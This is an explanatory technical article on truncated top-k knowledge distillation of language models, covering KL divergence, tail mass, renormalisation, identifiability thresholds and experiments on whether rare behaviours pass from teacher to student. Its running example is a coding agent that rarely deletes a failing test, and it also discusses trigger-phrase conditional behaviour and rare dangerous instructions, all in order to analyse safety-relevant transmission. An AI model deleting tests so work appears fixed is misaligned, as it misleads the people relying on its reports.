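# What truncated distillation fails to transmit about a model's dispositions

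## What is truncated distillation, and in what ways can a behaviour be rare?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the *student*, to imitate another, the *teacher*. The teacher is usually larger, and the aim is usually to keep most of its ability at a fraction of its running cost. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now use distillation routinely. Many use a shortened form called *truncated distillation*, in which the student has to match only the most probable part of the teacher's output at each training step, and the rest is left out of the training signal.

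Truncation drops the improbable part of the teacher's output distribution, which may hardly matter for ordinary tasks but could matter for rare behaviour. A model that gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 requests will pass most tests of a few hundred prompts, yet will still give them about a hundred times in every million requests. Whether a student picks up such a behaviour from its teacher, or loses one it already had, depends on what the student trains on and on the sense in which the behaviour is rare.

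### From logits to text

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)}}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. Exponentials are always positive, so every token gets some probability, however tiny. The probability of a whole response is the product of each token's probability given the text before it.

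Software that generates text rarely uses this distribution unchanged. A *sampling temperature* $T$ replaces it with $p_T(v) \propto p(v)^{1/T}$. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.988 and 0.012. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable token. Always choosing that token is called *greedy decoding*. Top-k sampling truncates the distribution to the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling truncates it to the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both give every other token probability zero and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

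These settings are in everyday use. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) trains small models on a larger model's labels. One of them is the smallest model in Qwen3, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the paper runs it at the developers' recommended temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, tested its coding agents at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. Lowering top-p from 0.95 to 0.8 can remove a fairly likely token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1. Both remain available at 0.95, but at 0.8 the first reaches the threshold alone, so the model never writes the second, which it would otherwise have written one time in ten.

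### What the student trains on

Write $p$ for the teacher's next-token distribution and $q$ for the student's. The usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

*Forward KL* averages over the teacher's probabilities and *reverse KL* over the student's. The direction matters for rare behaviour. Suppose a position allows only an ordinary token and an unusual one, and the teacher gives the unusual token a probability of 1 in 100 while the student gives it 1 in 10,000. Forward KL is then about 0.036 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and reverse KL about 0.0095. If the two models swap probabilities, the two figures swap as well. Forward KL therefore penalises the student more for lacking a behaviour,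 and reverse KL penalises it more for overproducing one. *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL*, by Patiño, Rasul and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face (2026), describes the same asymmetry in terms of peaks in the teacher's distribution. Forward KL penalises a student for missing any peak, while reverse KL ignores the peaks that the student cannot cover.

*Logit distillation* trains a student on the teacher's next-token probabilities. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) uses this method. Its student minimises $-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$ at each position, where $p$ is the teacher's distribution over tokens and $q$ is the student's. This loss equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which doesn't depend on the student, so minimising either one gives the same training. Developers sometimes apply a temperature above one to both distributions first, which gives improbable tokens more weight.

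*Sequence distillation* uses only text that the teacher produced. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the target at each position then becomes one for the token the teacher produced and zero for all others, which makes distillation ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. Developers often have no alternative because, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out, many interfaces to closed models do not expose logits.

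Distillation methods also differ in where the training text comes from. *Off-policy* distillation uses text fixed in advance, typically written by the teacher. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher scores it token by token. *Look Before You Select* (2026) describes the standard version, in which both models compute their next-token distributions after each prefix of the student's response and training reduces the reverse KL between them. Patiño and colleagues favour on-policy training because the student can learn to recover from its own mistakes, which a teacher's text may never contain. However, the teacher can score what follows a mistake only if the student makes that mistake during training, which may not happen if the mistake is rare.

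### Truncation, and how far developers take it

In a truncated objective, a small set of tokens at each position stands in for the vocabulary. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, call the kept tokens the *head* and all the others the *tail*. The *tail mass* is the total probability that a model gives to the tail, here $m_p$ for the teacher and $m_q$ for the student. *Renormalisation* rescales the kept probabilities to sum to one. If a teacher's top three tokens have 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, and the tail mass is 0.05, the renormalised head is roughly 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05. With $S$ for the head, the truncated forward loss is

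$$\mathcal{L}_S = \sum_{v \in S} \tilde p(v)\log\frac{\tilde p(v)}{\tilde q(v)}, \qquad \tilde p(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1-m_p}, \quad \tilde q(v) = \frac{q(v)}{1-m_q}$$

The rescaling removes the teacher's and the student's tail masses from the comparison, and Khanbayov and Kurban prove that a loss of this form does not constrain the student's tail mass.

The recipe determines which tokens make up the head. Patiño and colleagues use the teacher's top tokens with forward KL and the student's with reverse KL. In their example, the text so far is "local AI is the", and the most likely next token is "way" for the teacher and "best" for the student. With a head of one token, forward KL therefore compares the two models on "way", and reverse KL compares them on "best".

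The main reason to truncate is to save storage, training time and memory. Modern vocabularies run from about 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, and a full target needs a number for each of them at every position. Patiño and colleagues estimate that a single 1,000-token text requires roughly 150 million log-probabilities for a Qwen model. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, the full set of logits for one position of Qwen3-8B takes 303,872 bytes, while a head of 256 tokens takes 1,536. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) of NVIDIA trained on about 906 million positions with a vocabulary the same size as Qwen3-8B's. Storing full targets for all of them would take about 275 terabytes, while storing 15 tokens per position takes about 80 gigabytes. The stored 15-token targets also cut the time per training step by 38%, and computing the student's output for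 only those tokens cut peak memory by a further 24%.

The cutoffs in recent work are small. Khanbayov and Kurban list values of 10, 16 and 32 tokens from studies of on-policy training, and of 100 to 128 from studies with stored targets. Even 128 is a tenth of one per cent of the smallest vocabulary in that range. Such cutoffs are workable because teachers usually put nearly all the probability on a few tokens. Ghita and Desai found that the top 15 tokens of their teacher, Qwen3-4B, held at least 99% of the probability at 93.4% of positions. The tail held more than 10% at one position in a hundred.

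Students trained on those 15 tokens did as well as full-vocabulary students on MMLU-Pro, a large benchmark of knowledge and reasoning questions. This is decent evidence about ability but weak evidence about the tail, because Ghita and Desai ran the benchmark with greedy decoding, and they also found that the students' disagreement with the teacher's full distribution grew as the head shrank. Other studies have found a penalty from truncation, and one of those Khanbayov and Kurban cite measured it at 0.11 nats with a head of 128.

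Large developers handle truncation differently. Google's Gemini team (2025) distilled its Flash and smaller models from a "k-sparse" copy of the teacher's distribution to save storage, but *Gemini 2.5* does not give the value of k. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Google's Gemma team, 2025) describes drawing 256 tokens per position at random, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, then setting the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and renormalising. This is a looser truncation than taking the top 256, since any token has some chance of being included. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes its pre-training only as similar to Gemma 3's. Alibaba trained smaller Qwen3 models on text those models had written, using KL divergence to match their logits to the teacher's, and its description mentions no cutoff.

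DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, instead keeps the full vocabulary when it merges more than ten specialist teachers into one student by on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Estimating the divergence from only the token the student wrote takes less computation, but the company found that this made the training signal noisy and training often unstable. Storing full logits for every teacher was infeasible, even on disk, so DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal state, a much shorter list of numbers, and recomputes the logits from it during training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* keeps the full vocabulary with over 40 teachers. A developer that holds the teacher's weights therefore truncates to save money or effort, while one that rents the teacher through an interface may have to truncate.

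Sequence distillation can also truncate the teacher's distribution through its sampling settings, which is easy to overlook. In *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), the teacher generated the training text at temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. If the teacher gives a token a 1 in 10,000 chance and a single rival nearly all the rest, the temperature alone lowers the token's chance to about 1 in 4.6 million. The top-p cutoff then removes it, so the token will never appear at that position, however much text is sampled.

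### Three ways of being rare

A *disposition*, as the word is used here, is the probability of a kind of behaviour $B$ in a model $M$, over a stated set of prompts $X$ and a stated way of sampling responses:

$$D(B) = \Pr_{x \sim X,\; y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, y \in B \,\right]$$

A behaviour's rate should be reported with both the sampling temperature and the source of the prompts. Lowering the temperature or drawing the prompts from customer-service logs instead of hacking forums changes the rate, even though the model's weights stay the same. Behaviours with the same low rate can also be rare in different ways. A behaviour may depend on a rare token at one position. It may be a rare response made up of tokens that are not rare individually. Or it may be *conditional behaviour*, which is common when the prompt has a particular feature, such as a trigger phrase, but rare overall because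 few prompts have that feature.

A coding agent asked to fix a failing test might delete it in 1 response out of 10,000. The deletion could depend only on the first token of the answer, which almost always begins a diagnosis but 1 time in 10,000 begins a delete command. Or it could take four successive choices, each with probability 1 in 10, such as calling the test outdated and then deciding the feature no longer needs testing. Since $0.1^4 = 0.0001$, the agent's disposition to delete the test is the same in both cases.

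Truncation affects the two routes differently. At most ten tokens can have a probability of 1 in 10 or more, so a head of ten, the smallest in the recent literature, is certain to include the agent's choice at every fork. Renormalisation also makes this route slightly more likely. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at each fork, the truncated targets imply a rate about 4% above the teacher's. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is guaranteed a place only if the head has at least 10,000 tokens. A smaller head may still include it, because inclusion depends on rank, and where the teacher is nearly certain of one token, a token at 1 in 10,000 can be the second most probable.

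A milder failure of this kind occurred in the NVIDIA experiments. Qwen3 closes its reasoning with a special tag before it answers. In preliminary runs, Ghita and Desai found that students trained on small heads often never produced the tag. They attribute this to heads that omit the tag, which give the student no direct training on when to stop reasoning. Adding the tags to every head helped, but some failures remained. With NVIDIA's own Nemotron Nano models, a head of 131 tokens was enough, but heads of 26 and 13 were not.

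However a behaviour comes to be rare, its overall rate determines how often it appears in sampled text. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance that a set of 10,000 sampled responses contains no instance of the behaviour is $(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%, and the chance of exactly one instance is also about 37%. Reducing the chance of no instances to 5% takes about 30,000 responses. A set of 10,000 that does contain the behaviour usually gives the student only one or two examples among thousands of ordinary ones.

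Logits are more informative than text here because they also record what the teacher might have written. Suppose the student trains on 10,000 untruncated samples of the teacher's answers to the request about the failing test. About 1,000 of them take the first fork towards deletion, 100 take the second and 10 take the third. In those 10, the teacher's logits give the last step a probability of 1 in 10, whether or not the text takes it.

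| Training signal from 10,000 teacher responses | One step at 1 in 10,000 | Four steps at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | The step is in the target in all 10,000 | The last step is in the target in about 10 |
| Top-k logits, k of 10 or more | In all 10,000 or in none, depending on rank | The last step is in the target in about 10 |
| Text only | One instance on average, none 37% of the time | One instance on average, none 37% of the time |

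Even if the head covers 99.99% of the probability at every step, a long text can easily contain a token from outside it. The chance that a 1,000-token response stays within the head throughout is $0.9999^{1000}$, about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of such responses contain at least one tail token. At 8,192 tokens, the length of the longest texts that Ghita and Desai trained on, the share is 56%. Most of these tokens will be harmless, such as an odd synonym or a typing error, but some may not be. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a study of AI agents calling software tools in which the head held 99.99% of the probability but left out tokens on which the right call depended.

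Conditional behaviour is a different problem again. Say the agent deletes the test every time the request contains a certain project name, and 1 request in 10,000 does. Over all requests the disposition is once more 1 in 10,000. On a request with the name in it, though, the deletion is the most probable thing the teacher can write, and even a head of one token contains it. Truncation is no obstacle. What matters is whether any such request is among the training prompts, and for 10,000 prompts drawn from ordinary use the chance that none is comes to 37% again. If none is, full logits are no help either, at least not directly. (A trait can also pass to a student through data whose content has nothing to do with it, which researchers call *subliminal learning*.)

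The student is usually a finished model too, with habits of its own. Patiño and colleagues asked two Gemma 4 models how to make a fire. The larger one, the teacher, warned about the risks and then explained how, while the smaller one, the student, refused. After 150 steps of distillation, the student also gave detailed instructions. They show sample answers and no measured rates, but the student clearly picked up the teacher's habit and lost its own. Both habits were what the models would ordinarily do with such a question. For behaviour that either model shows only once in 10,000 responses, one of these changes can happen without the other, so we have to ask separately whether the teacher's rare behaviour reaches the student and whether the student's own rare behaviour gets corrected.

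## What does a top-k objective leave unconstrained in the student?

A training loss can directly correct a student's rare behaviour only if it depends on that behaviour's probability. A renormalised top-k loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the top k tokens. To see how much this leaves unconstrained, we can split forward KL over the full vocabulary into parts and check which ones remain after truncation.

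### The three parts of forward KL

Take one position, with a fixed head $S$ and tail masses $m_p$ for the teacher and $m_q$ for the student. A head token's probability in the teacher is $p(v) = (1-m_p)\,\tilde p(v)$, where $\tilde p$ is the renormalised head. Rescaling the tail to sum to one gives another distribution, $\hat p$, and a tail token's probability is $p(v) = m_p\,\hat p(v)$. The student's probabilities factor in the same way. Each logarithm in forward KL then separates into a part for the masses and a part for the rescaled probabilities, and collecting them gives

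$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \underbrace{(1-m_p)\log\frac{1-m_p}{1-m_q} + m_p\log\frac{m_p}{m_q}}_{\text{gap in tail mass}} + (1-m_p)\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\tilde q)}_{\text{head mismatch}} + m_p\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)}_{\text{tail mismatch}}$$

The first part compares the two models as if the vocabulary had only two entries, "head" and "tail". The second compares the relative probabilities of the head tokens, and the third compares those of the tail tokens. None of the three can be negative, so the full divergence is zero only when all three are zero.

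Renormalised top-k training minimises only the head mismatch. *RELAY* (2026), which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, derives the same split for its own loss and notes that the full divergence can stay positive when the loss is zero. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) likewise concludes that the student gets no signal about how much total probability belongs on the head. Liquid AI built a loss on this split for the models in its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), keeping the first two parts and dropping only the third because the company had no teacher logits for it.

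Khanbayov and Kurban illustrate the problem with a vocabulary of twelve tokens and a head of four. (They write $q$ for the teacher and $p$ for the student, the reverse of the notation here.) The teacher gives the head tokens 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, which renormalise to 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and its tail mass is 0.20. Lowering the four head logits of a student identical to the teacher by $\ln 6$ divides the head's weight before normalisation by six, from 0.80 to about 0.13, and leaves the tail's weight at 0.20. After the softmax, the head has 0.40 and the tail 0.60. The ratios within the head are unchanged, so the truncated loss is still zero. The full KL is 0.335 nats, all of it from the gap in tail mass, and every tail token is three times as probable as in the teacher.

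The truncated loss also doesn't constrain how the student distributes probability within the tail. Suppose the teacher gives each of its eight tail tokens a probability of 0.025, and a student with the correct tail mass of 0.20 gives 0.193 to one of them and 0.001 to each of the others. The truncated loss is again zero, though the full KL is about 0.51 nats. The student produces that token nearly one time in five, while the teacher produces it one time in forty.

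### Full forward KL is lenient towards rare errors

Training on the full vocabulary restores the two missing parts, but it penalizes rare errors only weakly. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 1 in 1,000, the teacher gives it 1 in a million, and the two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. Forward KL is then about 0.001 nats. Nearly all of this comes from the 0.001 of probability that the other tokens have lost, because the token's own term is multiplied by the teacher's one-in-a-million probability. The total would therefore hardly change if the teacher gave the token 1 in a billion.

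Under reverse KL, the same error adds $0.001 \times \ln 1000 - 0.001$, or about 0.006 nats. If the teacher's probability were 1 in a billion, it would add about 0.013 nats. A student that splits two ordinary tokens 50/50 where the teacher splits them 60/40 has a forward KL of 0.020 nats. Forward KL therefore penalizes a small disagreement about ordinary wording twenty times as much as a thousandfold excess of a rare token.

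The gradients show the same imbalance. Ni, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ReTaCo*, give them for the logit of any token $j$:

$$\text{forward: } q(j) - p(j) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } q(j)\left(\log\frac{q(j)}{p(j)} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right)$$

For the rare token above, the forward and reverse gradients are about 0.001 and 0.007. In the 60/40 case, the forward gradient on each token is 0.1 in size. As the student's probability $q(j)$ for a token approaches zero, the reverse gradient vanishes, while the forward gradient approaches $-p(j)$. But if the teacher writes the token once in a million times, the forward gradient is only about one-millionth in size.

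### Rescaling only one model changes the result

Developers compute top-k losses in several ways, and these have different effects on the tail. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ResOPD*, prove that reverse KL with both models renormalised has a gradient of exactly zero on every omitted logit. If neither model is renormalised, the gradient on an omitted token $j$ is

$$-q(j)\sum_{v \in S} q(v)\left(\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} + 1\right)$$

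When the student matches the teacher exactly, the sum is positive, so gradient descent raises every omitted logit and moves the student away from the match. For a fixed head, this loss is lowest when the student gives each head token $1/e$ of the teacher's probability, about 37%. If the teacher's tail mass is 0.01, this student's is about 0.64.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on-policy with reverse KL. Their head combined the student's ten most probable tokens with the teacher's ten. Without renormalisation, training was unstable and scores on competition mathematics fell. They argue that renormalisation closes an "optimization loophole" because rescaling returns any probability that leaks out of the head. Khanbayov and Kurban accept the experimental result but reject this explanation for any head that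 the teacher fixes in advance. Renormalisation removes the student's incentive to move probability into the tail but does not penalise the student for doing so.

Forward KL instead lowers the student's tail mass if the teacher is renormalised and the student keeps its full softmax. Ni and colleagues show that the loss is then $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\tilde q) - \log(1-m_q)$. The second term is smallest when the student's tail mass $m_q$ is zero, so training keeps lowering it even after the student has matched the teacher. Adding full reverse KL with equal weight doesn't remove the effect. When the teacher's tail mass is small, the student that minimises the combined loss has only about 37% as much.

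| Loss on a fixed head | Effect on the student's tail tokens |
|---|---|
| KL in either direction, both models renormalised | None |
| Forward KL, only the teacher renormalised | Lowers them towards zero |
| Forward KL, neither model renormalised | Lowers them towards zero |
| Reverse KL, neither model renormalised | Raises them when the student matches the teacher |

The downward push on a tail token is proportional to the student's own probability for it, so a token with a probability of one in a million gets a push of about one millionth. A developer therefore can't determine what a top-k recipe does to rare behaviour from the value of k alone.

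### What the two theorems prove

In a real model the logits cannot move independently. The student's last internal state $h$ and each token $v$'s weights $w_v$ are lists of $d'$ numbers, and the token's logit is their product $w_v^\top h$. A change in $h$ that corrects the head therefore also moves the tail logits. Khanbayov and Kurban's two theorems describe what the renormalised loss can and cannot do under this constraint when the head does not depend on the student.

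Renormalised head probabilities depend only on the differences between head logits. They therefore depend on $h$ only through the directions $w_v - w_{v_0}$, where $v_0$ is any one of the head tokens, and a head of $k$ tokens has at most $k-1$ such directions. Theorem 1 states that the truncated loss has zero gradient along all the others. With a head of 64 and a state of 2,048 numbers, that leaves at least 1,985 directions out of 2,048. The student's tail mass, however, generally does change along them, since its gradient is

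$$\nabla_h m_q = -m_q(1-m_q)\,\Delta_q$$

Here $\Delta_q$ is the average weight vector of the head tokens minus that of the tail tokens, with both averages weighted by the student's probabilities. The tail mass would stay unchanged only if $\Delta_q$ lay entirely in the span of the $k-1$ head directions.

To check this on real models, they measured gradients at 256 positions with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-0.6B as the student. The truncated gradient's component in the free directions was about $2$ to $3 \times 10^{-15}$ of its length, which is rounding error. For the tail-mass gradient, the fraction in those directions was 0.32 with a head of 64, 0.17 with a head of 256 and 0.0027 with a head of 1,024. Most of the tail-mass gradient therefore lies in directions along which the loss has a gradient. But the loss gradient corrects the head's ratios, and the tail mass moves as a side effect.

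Theorem 1 shows that if the state moves along the free directions, the truncated loss does not restore the tail mass. It does not prove that the tail mass will drift, but the state is likely to move this way because each update changes parameters that all positions share.

Theorem 2 compares the truncated gradient with the full one:

$$\nabla_h \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \nabla_h \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\tilde q) + \left(m_p\Delta_p - m_q\Delta_q\right)$$

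where $\Delta_p$ is the same head-minus-tail difference with the teacher's probabilities as weights. Truncated training computes only the first term on the right. Where that term reaches zero, the full gradient equals the second, which vanishes only if $m_p\Delta_p = m_q\Delta_q$. Even if the two tail masses agree, the student's average tail token must also match the teacher's, and the truncated loss contains no information about the tail that could bring this about.

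Only Theorem 2 carries over fully to real training, where all positions share one set of parameters. Each position has its own free directions, and the directions that are free at all positions soon run out. In a test with random weights, a state of 512 numbers and a head of 64 tokens, the number of shared free directions fell from 449 at one position to 386 at two, 260 at four, 9 at eight and none at nine. With a state of 2,048 numbers, they would run out after about 33 positions, far fewer than a training batch contains. So no single shift of the internal state leaves the loss unchanged at every position. Theorem 2 still holds because it is an exact identity at each position and can be summed over positions, so the full gradient is still the truncated gradient plus a sum of tail terms that training never evaluates.

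In practice, training also failed to reach the point where the truncated gradient vanishes. Khanbayov and Kurban predicted that in a long run the truncated gradient would fall to zero while the full gradient levelled off above zero. Over 5,000 steps, the truncated gradient fell from 0.162 to about 0.134 within the first 250 steps and stayed there, while the full gradient rose from 0.152 to 0.173. They report the prediction as falsified. The result does show full and truncated training behaving differently, since the full gradient kept growing after the truncated one had stopped shrinking.

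### How many tokens determine the teacher's distribution

The teacher's logits also come from a short internal state of $d$ numbers, so a large enough head determines the tail exactly. The renormalised probabilities of $k$ tokens give $k-1$ independent log-ratios, each of which is a linear equation in the $d$ unknowns. With fewer than $d$ equations, many states fit, and they imply different tails. Once $k$ reaches $d+1$, only one state fits, provided the equations are linearly independent, and anyone with the teacher's output weights can compute every token's probability. For Qwen3-8B, whose state has 4,096 numbers, 4,097 head tokens determine all 151,936 probabilities. This *identifiability threshold* was already known from research on extracting the output layers of commercial models through their interfaces.

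Khanbayov and Kurban tested the threshold by trying to reconstruct the full distributions of seven teachers from heads of different sizes. The teachers came from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families and had up to 70 billion parameters. With heads of $d+1$ tokens or more, the median error was below a millionth of a nat for all seven. It first fell below that level at exactly $d+1$ tokens for the three Qwen3 teachers and at $d$ tokens for two Llama teachers, though the Llama error at $d$ was not zero. They did not measure smaller heads for the Gemma teachers. With a head of 256 tokens, the reconstruction for Qwen3-1.7B was off by 0.485 nats.

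The heads they found in published distillation work are 14 to about 500 times smaller than the threshold. Such a head cannot determine the teacher's tail at that position, whatever the student does with it. But a student trains on millions of positions, and a token in the tail at one is often in the head at another. The threshold limits what a single observation reveals, and says much less about what a student can work out from all of them together. Nor does passing the threshold guarantee that a student trained with a renormalised loss will recover the tail, since gradient descent on a smaller network is not the same as solving the equations. (Storing the teacher's state itself avoids the problem, as DeepSeek does.)

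### How far the tail drifts in training

Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether the missing constraint matters by training Llama-3.2-1B to imitate Llama-3.1-8B for 500 steps, either on the teacher's top 256 tokens or on the full vocabulary. They repeated each condition with six random seeds, and results were nearly identical across seeds. They ran both versions with and without the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the training text, which is $-\log q(v)$ for the token $v$ that came next. Because this loss uses the student's full softmax, it lowers the logits of all the other tokens, including those in the tail. The table gives the student's average tail mass outside the teacher's top 256 tokens. The teacher's was 0.0216.

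| Training loss | Start | End, top 256 | End, full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.0496 | 0.0784 | 0.0471 |
| Distillation plus cross-entropy | 0.0496 | 0.0542 | 0.0468 |

Without cross-entropy, the truncated student ended about twice as far from the teacher as it began, and it was still moving away when training stopped. Adding cross-entropy cut the difference between the two students by a factor of about four, but the truncated student still ended further from the teacher than it started. It was also less well calibrated than the full-vocabulary student, with an expected calibration error (the typical gap between a model's confidence and accuracy) of 0.019 against 0.013.

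The full-vocabulary students did surprisingly little better in absolute terms. They closed only about a tenth of the original gap and still had more than twice the teacher's tail mass. Khanbayov and Kurban had predicted that these students would converge to the teacher, and that the truncated students' drift would track its starting value. They count the result as only partial support. The correction was probably slow in part because forward KL penalizes the gap so lightly. At a position with the average tail masses from the start of training, the gap adds only about 0.010 nats to the loss.

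The extra tail probability went mostly to common word fragments, such as "re", "pre" and "un", which often fall just outside the top 256. When tokens were ranked by how much probability they gained, no rare tokens appeared near the top. The drift could still be harmful, because a token that begins a dangerous command could go from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 without ranking near the top. All of these experiments measure divergence, tail mass or the quality of next-token prediction, and none counts unsafe responses.

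Drift fell steadily as the head grew. In runs without cross-entropy, the final gap in tail mass was 0.279 with a head of 16, 0.143 with 64, 0.057 with 256, 0.018 with 1,024 and 0.0046 with 4,096. Part of this fall occurs because a larger head leaves the teacher with less tail mass, 0.0216 at 256 tokens and 0.0018 at 4,096. If the student's tail mass exceeds the teacher's at 4,096, as it did at 256, it is roughly three and a half times the teacher's in both cases. A larger head therefore reduces total misplaced probability, but may do little to reduce the relative excess in the tail, which matters more for rare behaviour.

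How the recipe chooses the head also matters. In Khanbayov and Kurban's comparison, the final gap was 0.327 when the head was the teacher's top ten tokens and 0.200 when it was the combined set used by Liu and colleagues. A combined head gives some protection because the loss acts on a tail token once it enters the student's top ten, but not before. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the student's tail probability rose during training when the teacher chose the head, but not when the student did. The rise appeared with heads of 64 tokens or fewer and was more pronounced with longer responses.

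The largest effect in these experiments came from on-policy training. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen3-0.6B on its own responses using forward KL and no cross-entropy, with targets from Qwen3-8B. They then compared the top 100 tokens with the full vocabulary at positions where the teacher's entropy was low, because it concentrated its probability on a few tokens, and at positions where its entropy was high.

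| Held-out KL to the teacher, in nats | Top 100 | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Low-entropy positions | 0.451 | 0.418 |
| High-entropy positions | 4.030 | 0.595 |

Truncation added 8% to the divergence at low-entropy positions and 578% at high-entropy ones, where the forward KL reached 4.03 nats. At that level, the student gives each token about one fifty-sixth of the teacher's probability, in a geometric average over what the teacher would write. With the full vocabulary, it gives a little over half. A larger effect at high-entropy positions makes sense because the teacher is likely to have most of its probability outside the top 100 tokens there. These positions include many points at which a response can go in several directions. The result comes from one pair of models and a training recipe without cross-entropy, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other setups.

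### Does truncation cost anything?

Truncation is usually justified on the grounds that the tail holds very little probability, and this also applies to on-policy training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the tokens in both the student's and the teacher's top-k sets held 97–99% of each model's probability throughout training. The remaining 1–3% may well be negligible for ordinary performance, but it is at least a hundred times the probability of a behaviour that occurs one time in 10,000.

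Several studies report that truncation does no harm, or even helps. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, distilled Llama 3.1 8B into a student of about 3.2 billion parameters and found nearly identical training losses with the full vocabulary and with the top 100 tokens. They did not renormalise, so their loss still acted on the tail. Khanbayov and Kurban reply that matching the training loss is a weaker result than matching the quality of a full-vocabulary student.

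Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, varied the cutoff while training 1.9-billion-parameter students from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Scores differed little between cutoffs, and keeping the top 50 tokens did best. The study had no full-vocabulary student for comparison, because storing complete targets would have taken 58.6 petabytes. It also tested the students with greedy decoding, so the scores, like Ghita and Desai's, are weak evidence about the tail.

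In *BiLD*, Li, Zhou and Song (2024) argue that the tail is mostly noise and that students learn better without it. Their loss compares the differences between pairs of top-8 logits. A 3-billion-parameter student trained with it averaged 71.85 across 13 language tasks, against 71.21 with full KL and 70.57 with ordinary top-k KL, so in this case the gain came from the new loss and not from truncation itself. Adding the same constant to every kept logit leaves their differences unchanged, so this loss doesn't constrain tail mass for a fixed head either.

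Other studies find clear costs. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, trained students of 300 million parameters from scratch with a 3-billion-parameter teacher:

| Tokens kept | Language-modelling loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Full vocabulary | 2.75 | 0.7% |
| No distillation | 2.81 | 1.2% |

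Distillation on only the top 12 tokens was worse than no distillation. Even with 300 tokens, the training gradient was 30 degrees away from the full-vocabulary gradient. The students became overconfident in the head tokens. The drift described above is not the cause, because these students keep their full softmax and the loss pushes their tails towards zero.

Benchmarks can easily miss this kind of harm, as a larger run by Anshumann and colleagues shows. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on 50 tokens per position had a loss of 2.40, worse than the 2.34 of a full-vocabulary student and the 2.37 of a student trained without distillation. Yet it scored 57.1 on tests of language understanding, close to the full-vocabulary student's 57.5 and well above the 55.6 achieved without distillation. The truncated student had learned useful knowledge from the head of the distribution, although it predicted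 text less well overall.

Whether training includes cross-entropy, the ordinary loss on the text, seems to explain part of the disagreement between studies. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) measured the 0.11-nat penalty mentioned earlier for a head of 128, and a 0.13-nat penalty for keeping the top 90% of the probability. When training also included cross-entropy, the result with a head of 128 was statistically indistinguishable from full distillation. This agrees with the drift experiments, in which cross-entropy removed most of the difference between truncated and full training.

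Khanbayov and Kurban proposed another explanation for the disagreement, but their experiments did not support it. They guessed that truncation helps when the teacher ranks its tail tokens inconsistently across texts, so a less consistent tail should favour a smaller head. They tested this in three settings modelled on the conflicting studies: fine-tuning for specific tasks, pre-training and tool use. In all three, the divergence kept falling as the head grew, up to the largest size tested. An extended test with heads of up to 4,096 tokens gave the same result, though going beyond 1,024 reduced the divergence by at most 0.85%.

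The choice of models had a larger effect than the cutoff in their off-policy runs. With a head of 64 tokens, the held-out divergence was 0.430 nats when Qwen3-8B taught the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.825 when it taught the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Increasing the head to 1,024 tokens lowered the smaller student's divergence only to 0.731. A developer who wants a student closer to its teacher overall would gain more from a larger student than from storing more of the tail. These divergences are averages over all tokens, though, so we can't tell from them which choice does more for the rare ones.

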